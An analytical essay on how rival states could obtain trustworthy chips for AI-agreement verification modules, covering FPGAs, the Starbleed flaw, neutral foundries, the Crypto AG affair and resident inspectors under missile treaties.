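Huang set out the reasoning in his Bunnie Studios blog post *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* Anyone can compute a program's fingerprint just before running it and compare it with the fingerprint of the version that experts reviewed. A chip can't be checked this way, but an FPGA moves most of the design into a file, called a bitstream, that can. Volunteers have also documented much of the bitstream format for Xilinx's 7-series, the family that includes the Spartan-7. They can't explain every bit, but Huang expects them to notice a file that switches on an undocumented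 feature. *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (2021) describes a related check that extracts properties of the circuit from the bitstream and compares them with the source code.

The blank chip itself could still be sabotaged. Precursor's source code includes a 64-bit number that the owner can change at random, and each value makes the design software arrange the same circuit differently, so a saboteur who alters a few cells can't tell what those cells will end up doing. Huang thinks that altering enough cells to be sure of hitting something important would make the chip visibly larger on an X-ray. He compares the random arrangement to a common software defence that shuffles where a program sits in memory, and admits that "it's not bulletproof".

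Two states could go further than a single owner by buying stock parts from distributors in several countries and drawing lots to decide which to use. A manufacturer that wanted to tamper with the modules would then have to alter every part of that type, including those in its own country's equipment. The states would choose the random number only after the draw. Each would publish the fingerprint of a secret number, and once both had done so, they would reveal the numbers and combine them, so that neither could control the result. Each could then build the same bitstream and compare its file with the other's.

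The Spartan-7 in Precursor has 32,600 lookup tables. Suppose a saboteur has altered ten of them and circuits are placed uniformly at random. The alarm circuit would land on an altered table about once in 3,300 placements. If a million modules each had their own placement, about 300 would have a compromised alarm, too few to hide much. A larger circuit is more likely to include an altered table. One of Precursor's hashing blocks takes up about 2,800 tables, and a block of that size has a 59 percent chance of including at least one altered table. A single altered table will rarely be enough to leak a secret, but random placement, like inspection by sampling, still protects the prover less than the verifier.

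Real placement is also less random than this, because the software keeps connected cells together and close to the pins they use. At half an hour each, a million separate placements would take a thousand computers three weeks. Preparing a thousand versions and assigning them by lot would be nearly as good.

Buying at random becomes harder as the order grows. A buyer can get a few hundred chips from distributors' stock, but the manufacturer will know who is ordering a million. Many people also handle stock parts before they reach the buyer. Huang warns that somebody can buy a product, tamper with it and return it to the seller in its original box.

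### Blocks that always do the same job

Random placement protects only the fabric. An FPGA also contains circuits that stay in the same place and do the same job whatever the customer loads:

- The configuration engine handles the entire design in decrypted form. A small change could make it accept a file that nobody approved.
- The transceivers send and receive all high-speed data. In a module that watches a network link, a Trojan there could wait for a trigger in the prover's own traffic.
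- The key storage holds the key that decrypts the bitstream, either in fuses or in memory with a backup battery.
- The debug ports let engineers load a design and read back the chip's internal state.

A saboteur needs only one small change in any of these. Neither the dopant-level Trojan nor the analog one makes a chip larger, so Huang's X-ray would miss both.

In 2012 Skorobogatov and Woods found they could read a protected design out of an Actel FPGA through its debug port. Ender and colleagues call this a bug that might be a backdoor. Precursor disables one internal port of this kind, and Bunnie Studios' *What is a System-on-Chip (SoC)* points out that an inspector can confirm this from the bitstream. But the bitstream shows only that the loaded circuit doesn't use that port, not whether the silicon has another way in.

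Microscopes would help less with FPGAs than with an open chip, because FPGA vendors keep their layouts secret. Inspectors could compare stock parts with one another but not with the intended layout, so they would notice a chip that differed from the rest but miss a flaw the vendor had put in all of them. Two governments could avoid this problem by having a foundry make an FPGA from an open design kit. The layout would then be public, and the governments could still choose the circuit after manufacture. Researchers have made FPGAs this way, but with far less capacity than commercial ones.

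### Starbleed

The best-known failure of a fixed block is Starbleed, a flaw Ender and colleagues disclosed in April 2020. Xilinx's 7-series encrypts the bitstream so that somebody who copies the file can neither read nor change it. The researchers showed that an attacker with the encrypted file and access to a configuration port could make the chip decrypt the file. They recovered the whole design from one chip in 3 hours and 42 minutes, without special equipment. They could also produce altered files that the chip accepted as genuine. Ruhr University Bochum (2020) noted that an attacker may eventually be able to do this remotely.

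The design had two mistakes. The configuration engine acted on decrypted data before checking that it was genuine, and the key for that check was inside the encrypted file, so an attacker who broke the encryption could also forge a bitstream. Xilinx confirmed the flaw within a day of hearing about it in September 2019 and said that only new silicon could fix it. A bitstream can change the fabric but not the engine that loads the bitstream. At the time, the 7-series brought in about 35 percent of Xilinx's revenue. The newer UltraScale chips were not vulnerable.

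Ender and colleagues suggested adding a circuit outside the chip that would wipe the key during an attack, but in Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, Huang reports several easy ways around it. Precursor's resistance to tampering now depends on the glue that owners pour over its memory chip and debug port.

Two governments that publish their design don't need to keep most of the bitstream secret. The danger is forgery, since a prover that could load its own bitstream could make every module report compliance. The flaw went unnoticed for years in one of the most closely studied chip families. Nothing suggests that Xilinx planted it, but a deliberate flaw could also go unnoticed for years.

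Huang kept the 7-series anyway. He prefers chips with well-understood weaknesses, and years of study had revealed no hidden key store in it and no special access for law enforcement. That choice is reasonable for a device its owner carries, but poor for a module that will spend years in the prover's building.

### What NSA requires

NSA's guidance for FPGAs is more complete than its guidance for custom chips and covers all three levels of assurance. *Field Programmable Gate Array Level of Assurance 1 Best Practices* (2024) covers cheap attacks that need only one point of access. *Field Programmable Gate Array Level of Assurance 3 Best Practices* (2023) is for systems whose failure would cause extremely grave harm.

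| | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's resources | Public technology and less than six person-years | A priority effort by a nation state |
| Buying the chips | Authorised vendors; guarded storage and shipping; either an identity check with the vendor or physical tests on a random sample | Authorised vendors; guarded storage and shipping; both the identity check and physical inspection |
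| Staff | Cleared staff, or extra checks on uncleared ones | Staff with at least a Secret clearance |
| Loading the bitstream | Check that the file is genuine at every load; block read-back; disable test pins | The same, using a mechanism that DoD has evaluated |
| The vendor's own chip design | A survey of the devices in use | A possible threat, which DoD's hardware specialists must assess |

NSA treats tampering with the vendor's chip design as a relevant threat only at Level 2 and above. At Level 1, it also waives the most demanding physical test, recovering the design from the silicon, which it says matters more at higher levels.

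The rules for loading a bitstream would suit a treaty well because both sides could check that the module follows them. The rules for buying the chip would be unsuitable because they rely on the vendor. In the identity check, the chip proves that it holds a private key, and the vendor confirms that the key belongs to a genuine part. This exposes counterfeits, but a Chinese buyer would be asking an American company to vouch for its own product. NSA has a similar problem with the factories, most of which it says are foreign-owned and outside its control. It also says it can think of feasible attacks on every fabrication countermeasure it has considered.

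### American and Chinese suppliers

The largest vendors of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are American. AMD, which bought Xilinx in 2022, and Altera lead the market, while Lattice and Microchip sell mostly smaller parts. TSMC makes nearly all of AMD's FPGAs, chiefly in Taiwan. It also makes Altera's older families, while Intel, Altera's former owner, makes many of the newer ones. Lattice and Microchip use Asian foundries too. An FPGA from an American vendor is therefore often made in Asia, but China would have reason to distrust the American design even if it trusted the factory.

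China's FPGA vendors include Pango, Anlogic, Gowin and Fudan Microelectronics. Most of their chips use processes of 28 nm or older, the same generation as Xilinx's 7-series. Some have relied on TSMC, but SMIC can make chips at 28 nm, so China could probably produce a mid-range FPGA domestically. It would struggle to match the largest American FPGAs, whose transceivers are fast enough for a link between servers.

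Both states could therefore supply an FPGA for a modest module, but whether either should rely on the other's is more doubtful. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts any processing chip made outside the relying party's country as untrusted, even after inspection. Cankaya would still use FPGAs in network taps, but would have chips from separate supply chains check each other.

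### Replacing a broken algorithm

An FPGA's logic can be replaced in the field, and recent discoveries about cryptography have made this more valuable. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain widely used cryptographic algorithms during tests of unreleased AI models. The flaws are mathematical, so better engineering can't remove them. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but they said NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected. They also said they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

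If a module signs its reports with an algorithm that turns out to be weak, anyone who can exploit the weakness can forge the reports. Huang estimates that adding a circuit to a fixed chip costs around $1 million in new masks and takes about 70 days, and somebody would then have to replace every installed module. An FPGA needs only a new bitstream. Most of the logic in Precursor is for cryptography, including a large engine for elliptic-curve arithmetic, and an update could replace that engine with something else.

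The replacement may not last either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was still a candidate rather than a finished NIST standard.

Being able to update an FPGA's logic is a smaller advantage over a fixed chip than it looks. Most security controllers include a processor that can run a new signature algorithm as software, and speed hardly matters for a module that signs a few reports an hour. Some parts of an FPGA also cannot be updated. For example, some Xilinx chips check their start-up files with RSA signatures in permanent hardware. If that kind of check became unsafe, the owners would have to replace the chips, as with Starbleed.

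The states would also have to agree on who may sign a new bitstream. Acting alone, the verifier could sign a circuit that copies the prover's secrets, and the prover could sign one that hides violations. The signing key should therefore be split so that neither can sign without the other, and both should be able to rebuild the bitstream from source before they sign. The module should also reject old versions, or the prover could reload a signed bitstream with a known flaw.

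Joint signing gives each side a veto, which is dangerous when one side knows more than the other. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before the public heard of them. A state with such early knowledge could exploit a weak algorithm while objecting to its replacement. To prevent this, the modules could sign every report with two algorithms based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. The agreement could also let either state demand a switch to an approved substitute without giving a reason. Both measures need spare room on the chip and the link. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature.

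### Price, power and speed

Huang says an FPGA costs perhaps 50 times as much as a fixed chip with the same functions and runs 5 to 10 times slower. It also uses roughly ten times as much power for the same logic, though this varies widely with the design. If a fixed chip costs $1 and its FPGA equivalent $50, the savings cover a $1 million mask set after about 20,000 chips, not counting the extra design work.

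Speed limits how much data the module can monitor. A SHA-3 circuit of the kind described earlier might run at 250 MHz on an FPGA and hash 1.4 gigabytes per second. Keeping up with a link of 100 gigabytes per second would take 71 such circuits. At about 4,000 lookup tables each, they would fill almost nine of Precursor's chips. A large data-centre FPGA could hold them all, but it costs thousands of dollars and has much more silicon to inspect.

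An FPGA is therefore most attractive for prototypes and for the first modules of an agreement, while the parties are still changing the design. Huang hopes to move Precursor's design to a fixed chip once outsiders have examined it for a couple of years. Two states could do the same, but the foundry would then once again know what every transistor was for.

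## Fabrication in neutral countries or by an international organization

A fixed chip needs a foundry that both states accept, and each has good reason to reject one on the other's territory. They could instead have the modules made in a third country, either by a commercial foundry under contract to both or in a factory that an international body owns and runs.

### Who would run the factory

| | Commercial foundry under contract | Factory of an international body |
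|---|---|---|
| Staff | The foundry hires them under local law | The body hires them, probably with a quota for each member state |
| Masks | The two states own them jointly; the foundry stores them | The body owns and stores them |
| Records | The foundry keeps them; the contract gives both states copies | The body keeps them; its statute decides what members may see |
| Faults | The foundry answers under the contract | The body answers through arbitration |

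Foundries usually limit their liability to replacing or refunding bad wafers, which is little use to a state whose model weights have leaked. The two states would need their own remedy, such as the right to switch off every module from a suspect batch.

An international body could set stricter rules for its staff. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, forbids employees to take instructions from any government. But employees are still citizens of countries that could put pressure on them, and they often have family there. International bodies are also generally immune from national courts, and their members fund any compensation they pay, so an injured member state would partly be compensating itself.

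The order is small enough to favour a contract with an existing foundry over building a dedicated factory. A 300 mm wafer holds about 6,000 chips of 10 mm², so a million modules need roughly 170 wafers, before losses. The Taiwanese foundry UMC planned a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month for its newest line in Singapore, so the whole order equals about four hours of that line's output. A factory built only for verification modules would be idle nearly all the time. If it took other customers to cover its costs, it would differ from an ordinary foundry mainly in its ownership.

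### Four possible hosts

| Country | Existing factories and finest process | Owners | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | EM Microelectronic, about 180 nm | Swatch Group | Neutral, outside NATO and the EU; adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022 |
| Singapore | UMC, 22 nm; GlobalFoundries, 40 nm | Taiwanese shareholders; mainly Abu Dhabi | No alliance treaty with either power; hosts American warships on rotation |
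| Malaysia | SilTerra, about 110 nm | A Malaysian company and a Beijing investment fund, which bought it in 2021 | Non-aligned; has required permits since 2025 to re-export American AI chips |
| Austria | ams OSRAM, 180 nm | Stock-market investors | Neutral by constitutional law since 1955, but bound by EU sanctions |

Of the four countries, only Singapore has a process between 65 and 28 nm, the range that suits inspection best. Factories in the other three could make the small controller that holds a module's keys, but a chip they made to hash the traffic on a fast link between servers would have to be very large. Ireland is also militarily neutral and has a far more advanced factory, but Intel runs it.

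The difficulty with Singapore's foundries is who owns them. UMC is Taiwanese, and neither rival would regard it as neutral, because China claims Taiwan as its territory and Taiwan relies on American weapons. GlobalFoundries has its headquarters in New York State and makes chips for the US military, so China would probably regard it as American. Singapore's state investment company controlled a foundry, Chartered Semiconductor, until Abu Dhabi bought the foundry in 2009. SilTerra, in Malaysia, has a Chinese shareholder, which would worry the United States.

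None of the four hosts could keep a factory running alone. They all depend on American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and Japanese companies also supply much of the world's silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings. China refines most of the rare earths used in the machines' magnets and in some polishing compounds.

### Crypto AG

For decades, many governments bought their cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company based in Zug, in neutral Switzerland. Boris Hagelin, a Swede who had made a fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine for the US Army, opened the company in 1952. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, he moved his business to Switzerland partly because of Swedish taxes and partly because Swedish intelligence would not approve sales to countries such as Indonesia and Egypt.

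By then Hagelin already had an understanding with American intelligence. Miller (2020), in the Washington Post investigation *The intelligence coup of the century*, dates it to a 1951 dinner in Washington. Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to everybody else. Miller writes that Hagelin kept to the agreement from the start, but Crypto Museum reports that in 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he began secretly selling the new machines to barred countries. In 1960 the CIA paid him $855,000 to renew his commitment, plus $70,000 a year.

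In 1967 the company released an electronic machine, the H-460, whose inner workings NSA had designed. An NSA analyst had realised that a circuit could appear to produce an endless stream of random characters while repeating itself often enough for NSA's computers to find the pattern. This sometimes cut the time needed to break a code from months to seconds. The company made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest.

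The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company in equal shares in June 1970 for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. The company sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. At times in the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

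Customers had some warnings. In 1986 President Reagan described Libyan messages about a bombing in Berlin in enough detail to suggest that the United States was reading them. In 1992 Iran, which knew that Libya used the same machines, arrested a Crypto AG salesman who did not know they were rigged. The BND left the operation in 1993, and the CIA was sole owner from 1994 until it sold the company's assets in 2018. The full story came out in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on internal CIA and BND histories they had obtained.

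The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) then investigated. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported machines with breakable encryption. The service collected technical details so that it could read the messages too, and later did so with American consent. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's actions. It found the cooperation legal, but thought it wrong that no defence minister had been told before the one in office in 2019. Within the service, only the head and at most two other employees knew, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a partial English translation with commentary.

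### What Swiss neutrality did not guarantee

Swiss neutrality, a commitment about wars and alliances, did not stop the Swiss intelligence service from working with the CIA. GPDel points out that Swiss law still allows a foreign agency to use a Swiss company to spy on other countries, provided Swiss intelligence takes part. It also observes that companies in Switzerland benefit from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign agencies a reason to use them as cover.

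The host country also could not reliably tell who owned the company. Swiss federal police investigated the ownership in 1994 and 1995 and gave up without finding out, although another part of the Swiss government knew. Between 2011 and 2014, Swiss intelligence destroyed correspondence with foreign services that it should have kept. If an agreement left the only production records with a neutral host, those records could be destroyed too.

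GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because they could inspect the machines and influence their design. It concludes that Switzerland should buy encryption only from domestic suppliers. But buying from a domestic supplier does not guarantee secure equipment. SRF identified a second Swiss company, Omnisec, as having sold insecure devices to Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence services.

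The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected it had ties to the West. Its location in a neutral country reassured many smaller states but not the West's two main rivals, which are more like the parties that would need a verification module.

The case is weaker evidence about factories than about suppliers, because the flaw was in a secret design that came from the NSA. A public design would make such a flaw much harder to hide. A foundry could still make predictable numbers look random, as that flaw did, by using the dopant-level Trojan of Becker and colleagues.

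Two rules would have made the Crypto AG operation much more difficult. First, the factory's ultimate owners must be named, and either state can cancel the contract if they change. Second, both states draw their modules at random from the same batches. Crypto AG could sell rigged machines to Iran and sound ones to friendly governments because it decided which customers got which machines. With a random draw, a saboteur would have to accept the same flaw in its own side's modules.

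### How a large state can stop a neutral factory

The United States can restrict a foreign factory's chip sales if the factory uses American technology, software or equipment, as almost every foundry does. Under the US foreign direct product rule, chips made this way can need an American export licence.

The best-documented case involves TSMC in Taiwan and the Chinese company Huawei, then its second-largest customer. On May 15, 2020, the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to chips that Huawei had designed, wherever a foundry made them. It gave foundries 120 days to deliver wafers already in production. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after May 15 and stopped deliveries in mid-September. The United States cut off this supply without needing to send officials into the factory, even though TSMC had broken no Taiwanese law by supplying Huawei.

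China has begun to build a similar tool. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for some advanced chip production. It suspended the rules a month later during a trade truce with the United States.

The host government can also stop exports. In late 2019, just before the Crypto AG story broke, the Swiss economics ministry suspended the general export licences of the company's successors. GPDel found no legal or factual justification for this and thought the ministry wanted to avoid bad publicity. In June 2020 the Swiss government also put off decisions on individual exports until a criminal investigation finished. The Dutch government took powers in 2025 to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker.

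If both rivals had signed an agreement, they would presumably license the modules, but one could later withdraw the licence, or threaten to, in order to win another dispute. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, addresses this problem for neutral data centres by suggesting several in different countries, so that no host can demand concessions by threatening to close one. Doing the same with foundries would require a separate layout and inspections for each one.

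With an order this small, stockpiling is probably better. The foundry could make all the wafers, including spares, before the agreement took effect, and later sanctions could not undo that. But every module would come from one short production period, so a single undetected change to the masks could affect them all.

### CERN, ITER and the IAEA

Supporters of an international factory can cite several scientific and technical bodies that rival states have run together. As far as is publicly known, none of the three best-known examples has manufactured a security-critical chip.

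Among international organizations, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, comes closest to making its own chips. Its engineers design custom chips that survive the radiation inside particle detectors, and they negotiate access to design kits and production runs for partner institutes. Commercial foundries, including TSMC, make the wafers. Member states pay according to national income, and universities in many countries build parts of the detectors. The chips measure particles, so nobody has much reason to sabotage them. Politics also affects CERN, which ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

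ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has a more relevant membership: the United States, China, Russia, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. Members contribute mostly finished parts instead of money. Each member's agency orders its share from that member's own industry, and several members often make the same kind of component so that they all learn how. In 2022, assembly teams found that large vessel sections did not fit together accurately and that cooling pipes had cracked, and the repairs contributed to years of delay. Those faults were visible, but if rivals divided up a chip this way, each would make parts that the other could not fully check, as in split manufacturing.

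The IAEA is the closest model for security. It checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, using cameras and electronic seals that stay for long periods in buildings controlled by the inspected state. The cameras sign and encrypt their pictures inside tamper-indicating housings. The agency sets requirements, buys the cameras from commercial manufacturers rather than making them, and has specialists look for weaknesses before it approves a device. Member states, notably the United States and Germany, pay for much of the development.

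An agency for verification modules could copy this arrangement without owning a factory. It would own the specification and the masks, place the orders, and run a laboratory that takes samples apart. But the IAEA's devices mostly guard against cheating by one inspected state, and its member states accept commercial chips inside them. In an AI agreement, the states that pay for the device may also be the ones most suspected of cheating.

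### Neutral authorities and neutral data centres

Ilhan and colleagues argue for neutral third-party authorities that verify chip production, combined with ways of sharing manufacturing data without exposing secrets. A foundry might show a neutral auditor process records that it would refuse to show a foreign government. Such an authority could work in several countries and would apply the strictest checks to the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage, including verification modules.

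Having a neutral authority test the chips would be better than relying on a neutral factory alone, because the authority would produce evidence about the chips. But it would also know which checks it performs and which it omits, and that knowledge would help anyone planning a Trojan. Each rival would therefore want to repeat a random selection of the tests in its own laboratory. If only the authority could perform the tests, the rivals would have to take its word for the results, just as Crypto AG's customers had to take that company's word.

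Most other proposals use the neutral site for a stage after fabrication. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss a data centre secure enough for both sides to rerun some of the prover's AI work there. They mention building it in a neutral country, but think the equipment would still be untrusted by default. Someone would have to show that no supplier, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a weakness, which could take years of collaboration.

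In the more detailed account by Harack and colleagues, both sides would monitor the building, and normally nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Each might also reserve the right to wipe the computers to keep a physical attack on the building from exposing its secrets. They call the feasibility of such centres a major crux for AI verification. They also think it may be politically infeasible for rivals to jointly verify advanced chip production, because leading foundries and designers guard their trade secrets closely. This objection is weaker for a neutral foundry with a 180 nm process, which has fewer secrets that competitors still want.

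*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme meant to avoid the need for a jointly trusted chip. Network taps compute fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and an auditor can later demand that the original data be sent to a privacy-preserving verification facility. Both sides must still accept the facility's location and computers.

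### Who could still be bribed or coerced

A neutral factory removes one serious danger, which is that the American or Chinese government could order staff at a foundry in its own country to insert a Trojan. In Singapore or Switzerland, either government would have to recruit someone, buy the company, or persuade the host's intelligence service to help, all of which are slower and riskier than giving an order. The CIA still did all three in the Crypto AG case, and kept its ownership hidden for nearly fifty years.

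A large risk remains, because a designer and an integrator who collude are almost as dangerous without the manufacturer's help, as Rekhi and colleagues found. A neutral site also doesn't guarantee that the manufacturer won't join them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, a researcher warns that even a factory on American soil would face spies, and that "there are ways to leverage people". A neutral country has more foreign staff and probably a smaller counterintelligence service. The host also becomes a suspect, since it could read a module's secrets and trade them to either side, much as Swiss intelligence benefited from Crypto AG's weak machines.

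Both rivals would still have to inspect chips made at a neutral site, but they could agree more easily on how to do so, because both would be foreign customers with the same rights under one contract. Neither could refuse the other access on the grounds that its own military chips were made on the same production line. They could also require the foundry to give each of them the same number of chips from every batch, chosen at random, before it shipped the rest.

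## Factories with resident inspectors from both sides

A customer can take apart random chips from each batch, but must trust the factory about everything that happened earlier, including which masks it used and what happened to the rejected wafers. Two rival states could send their own inspectors to watch production. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each posted inspectors at one of the other's missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

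### What the missile inspectors checked

The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant in Russia had assembled both. American inspectors began work there in July 1988. Within days, a Soviet team started work at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors on site around the clock. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* reported that they would stay for 13 years.

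The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, lists the inspectors' powers. The host had to send every large shipment through one gate and declare beforehand whether it held a missile of the restricted size. They could weigh and measure any vehicle that came out, scan a closed missile canister, and look inside canisters eight times a year. They could also patrol the fence and put sensors on up to two other exits.

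At Votkinsk, the Americans installed 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that measured passing railcars and trucks. At Magna, the Soviet team had four cameras and measured vehicles with a long striped pole, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

Neither team followed the work inside the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, Anatoly Samarin, who led the first Soviet team, described its task as "to verify that output banned by the treaty is not shipped". A missile with a hidden defect would have passed inspection if its size was permitted.

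Checks at the factory gate would suit a treaty that requires counting AI chips. The online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, propose monitoring chip production. They argue that only two or three plants probably support the process used for most AI chips, and that inspectors can easily tell these chips from others. But an altered verification module can look exactly like an unaltered one, so inspectors checking these modules would have to go inside the factory.

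### The dispute over CargoScan

CargoScan was an American X-ray machine large enough to scan a railcar. It measured the second stage of the missile inside to determine whether it was an SS-20. Soviet officials had to approve the machine and its operating procedures before the Americans could use it. The Americans finished installing it in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February Soviet officials objected to its storage of data on magnetic tape, its safety procedures and the arrangements for operating it jointly.

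On March 1 a missile came out of the plant and the Americans asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, so the two sides parked the railcar in a climate-controlled building where the Americans could watch it. On March 9 the Soviets took the missile away unscanned, though they first opened its canister for the inspectors. Two more missiles left that day without a scan. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk revising the procedures. By the end of March CargoScan was in use, according to an official American history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

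The Soviets had agreed in the treaty to let the Americans scan missiles, but they delayed the scanning by disputing whether this machine was ready. The right to open a canister gave the inspectors another way to check the first missile. A chip agreement would need similar substitutes for any equipment that one side might refuse to approve.

### Monitoring under START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) continued the monitoring at Votkinsk from January 1995, but without X-rays. Inspectors measured the canisters, looked inside them and recorded an identifier inscribed on each missile. INF monitoring ended at both plants on May 31, 2001. START also gave Russia the right to monitor a plant in Promontory, Utah, but that right lapsed in April 2001 because the United States had stopped making the relevant missile (DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty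 (START)*).

For the next eight years only Russia had foreign monitors living at a missile plant. It refused an American request to extend the arrangement, and the last 20 inspectors left on December 4, 2009, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). The next treaty, New START, required only notice within 48 hours of a missile leaving a factory (NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). The Americans lost what Brookings' *The End of START* calls a good count of Russia's mobile missiles.

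A single chip factory on one rival's territory would have the same imbalance from the start. A neutral site or a pair of factories, one in each country, would avoid it.

### Measuring devices that both sides have to trust

The missile inspectors mostly needed to measure size, and a striped pole is hard to sabotage. Inspectors of nuclear warheads need electronic instruments. Arms-control specialists use "certification" for the host's confidence that such an instrument is safe and leaks no secrets, and "authentication" for the inspector's confidence that its readings are correct. For a verification module, the prover would want certification and the verifier would want authentication.

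Under New START, inspectors had to send any radiation detector they planned to use to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it in the inspectors' presence during an eight-hour examination, and kept it between inspections. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, report that inspectors then did little more than check that the detector responded to a test source. This was tolerable because the treaty used only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

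A more complicated instrument could pass such a test and still be rigged. Geelhood (2001) warned of hidden features that stay inactive until an outside signal triggers them, and the analog Trojan of Yang and colleagues works this way.

Britain and Norway tried to avoid the problem by designing an instrument together. In 2007 they began work on an information barrier that checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold. The designers used standard commercial components and wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, to see which would be easier to authenticate. They tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved its accuracy and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. The two countries' 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, still calls it a research tool and says several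 factors would make it challenging to use in real inspections.

Even with a joint design, somebody has to build the device and look after it, and each side wants to be the last to examine it in private. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) proposed that the two sides make several identical copies and the host certify them all. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home and dismantle. The spares go into storage under both sides' seals. The host has certified whichever copy the inspector uses, and it can't predict which copy the inspector will dismantle.

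*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, an earlier paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues at the same laboratory, warned that random selection changes the problem without solving it. The inspector gets more time and a private laboratory, but has to know that nobody has altered either copy since the draw, which is hard when one copy is inside the host's building.

Vavrek and colleagues tested a way to check a device without dismantling it. The inspector gives the device a secret series of random settings and records its output, then repeats the series after the host has had the device. In their test, this caught two software attacks on a gamma-ray detector. It would be a useful routine check on modules in storage or transit. But the first recording must come from an untampered device, so the method can't show that the factory made the chip correctly, and it could easily miss a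 Trojan triggered by a rare signal.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an information barrier made from analog components instead of digital chips, partly because nobody can yet completely inspect a digital chip with features smaller than a micron. A verification module has to handle digital data and sign its reports, so it can't avoid such chips. Watching the chips being made would give inspectors evidence that they can't get from the finished product.

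### A supervised run, step by step

Nobody is known to have made chips under inspection by two rival governments. The procedure below combines ordinary factory practice with the arms-control methods above. It assumes an existing foundry with a 65 nm process and an order of about 170 wafers, the earlier estimate for a million 10 mm² modules. Factories usually move wafers in lots of 25, so eight lots would cover the order with some to spare.

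1. When the layout file reaches the mask shop, each delegation computes its fingerprint on its own computer and compares it with the fingerprint of the approved file. The shop then corrects the shapes for optical distortion. Both delegations repeat the correction with the same software and settings, and check that their result matches the file that will drive the mask-writing machine.
2. The shop compares each finished mask with that file, as it would for any customer. The delegations pick areas at random and image them again with equipment of their own. The pattern on a mask is normally four times as large as on the wafer, which helps.
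3. Each delegation puts its own seal on the case of every approved mask. The foundry opens a case only when both are present, and both watch it destroy any rejected masks.
4. Every wafer has an engraved serial number. At each step the factory's computers record the lot, the machine, the settings and the mask. Both delegations receive a fingerprint of each record immediately, so the factory can't rewrite it later without their noticing.
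5. At every shift change the delegations count the wafers. The number started must equal the number finished, the number scrapped and the number still in production.
6. If a pattern prints badly, the factory can strip off the light-sensitive coating and expose the wafer again. This rework is routine, but it is also an opportunity to use a different mask, so both delegations must approve it and watch. They also watch the factory crush scrapped wafers. Otherwise someone could alter a "broken" wafer and return it to the line, or keep it as a supply of chips on which to practise attacks.
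7. Once the wafers are finished, each delegation chooses dies at random and takes them home to destroy and study.

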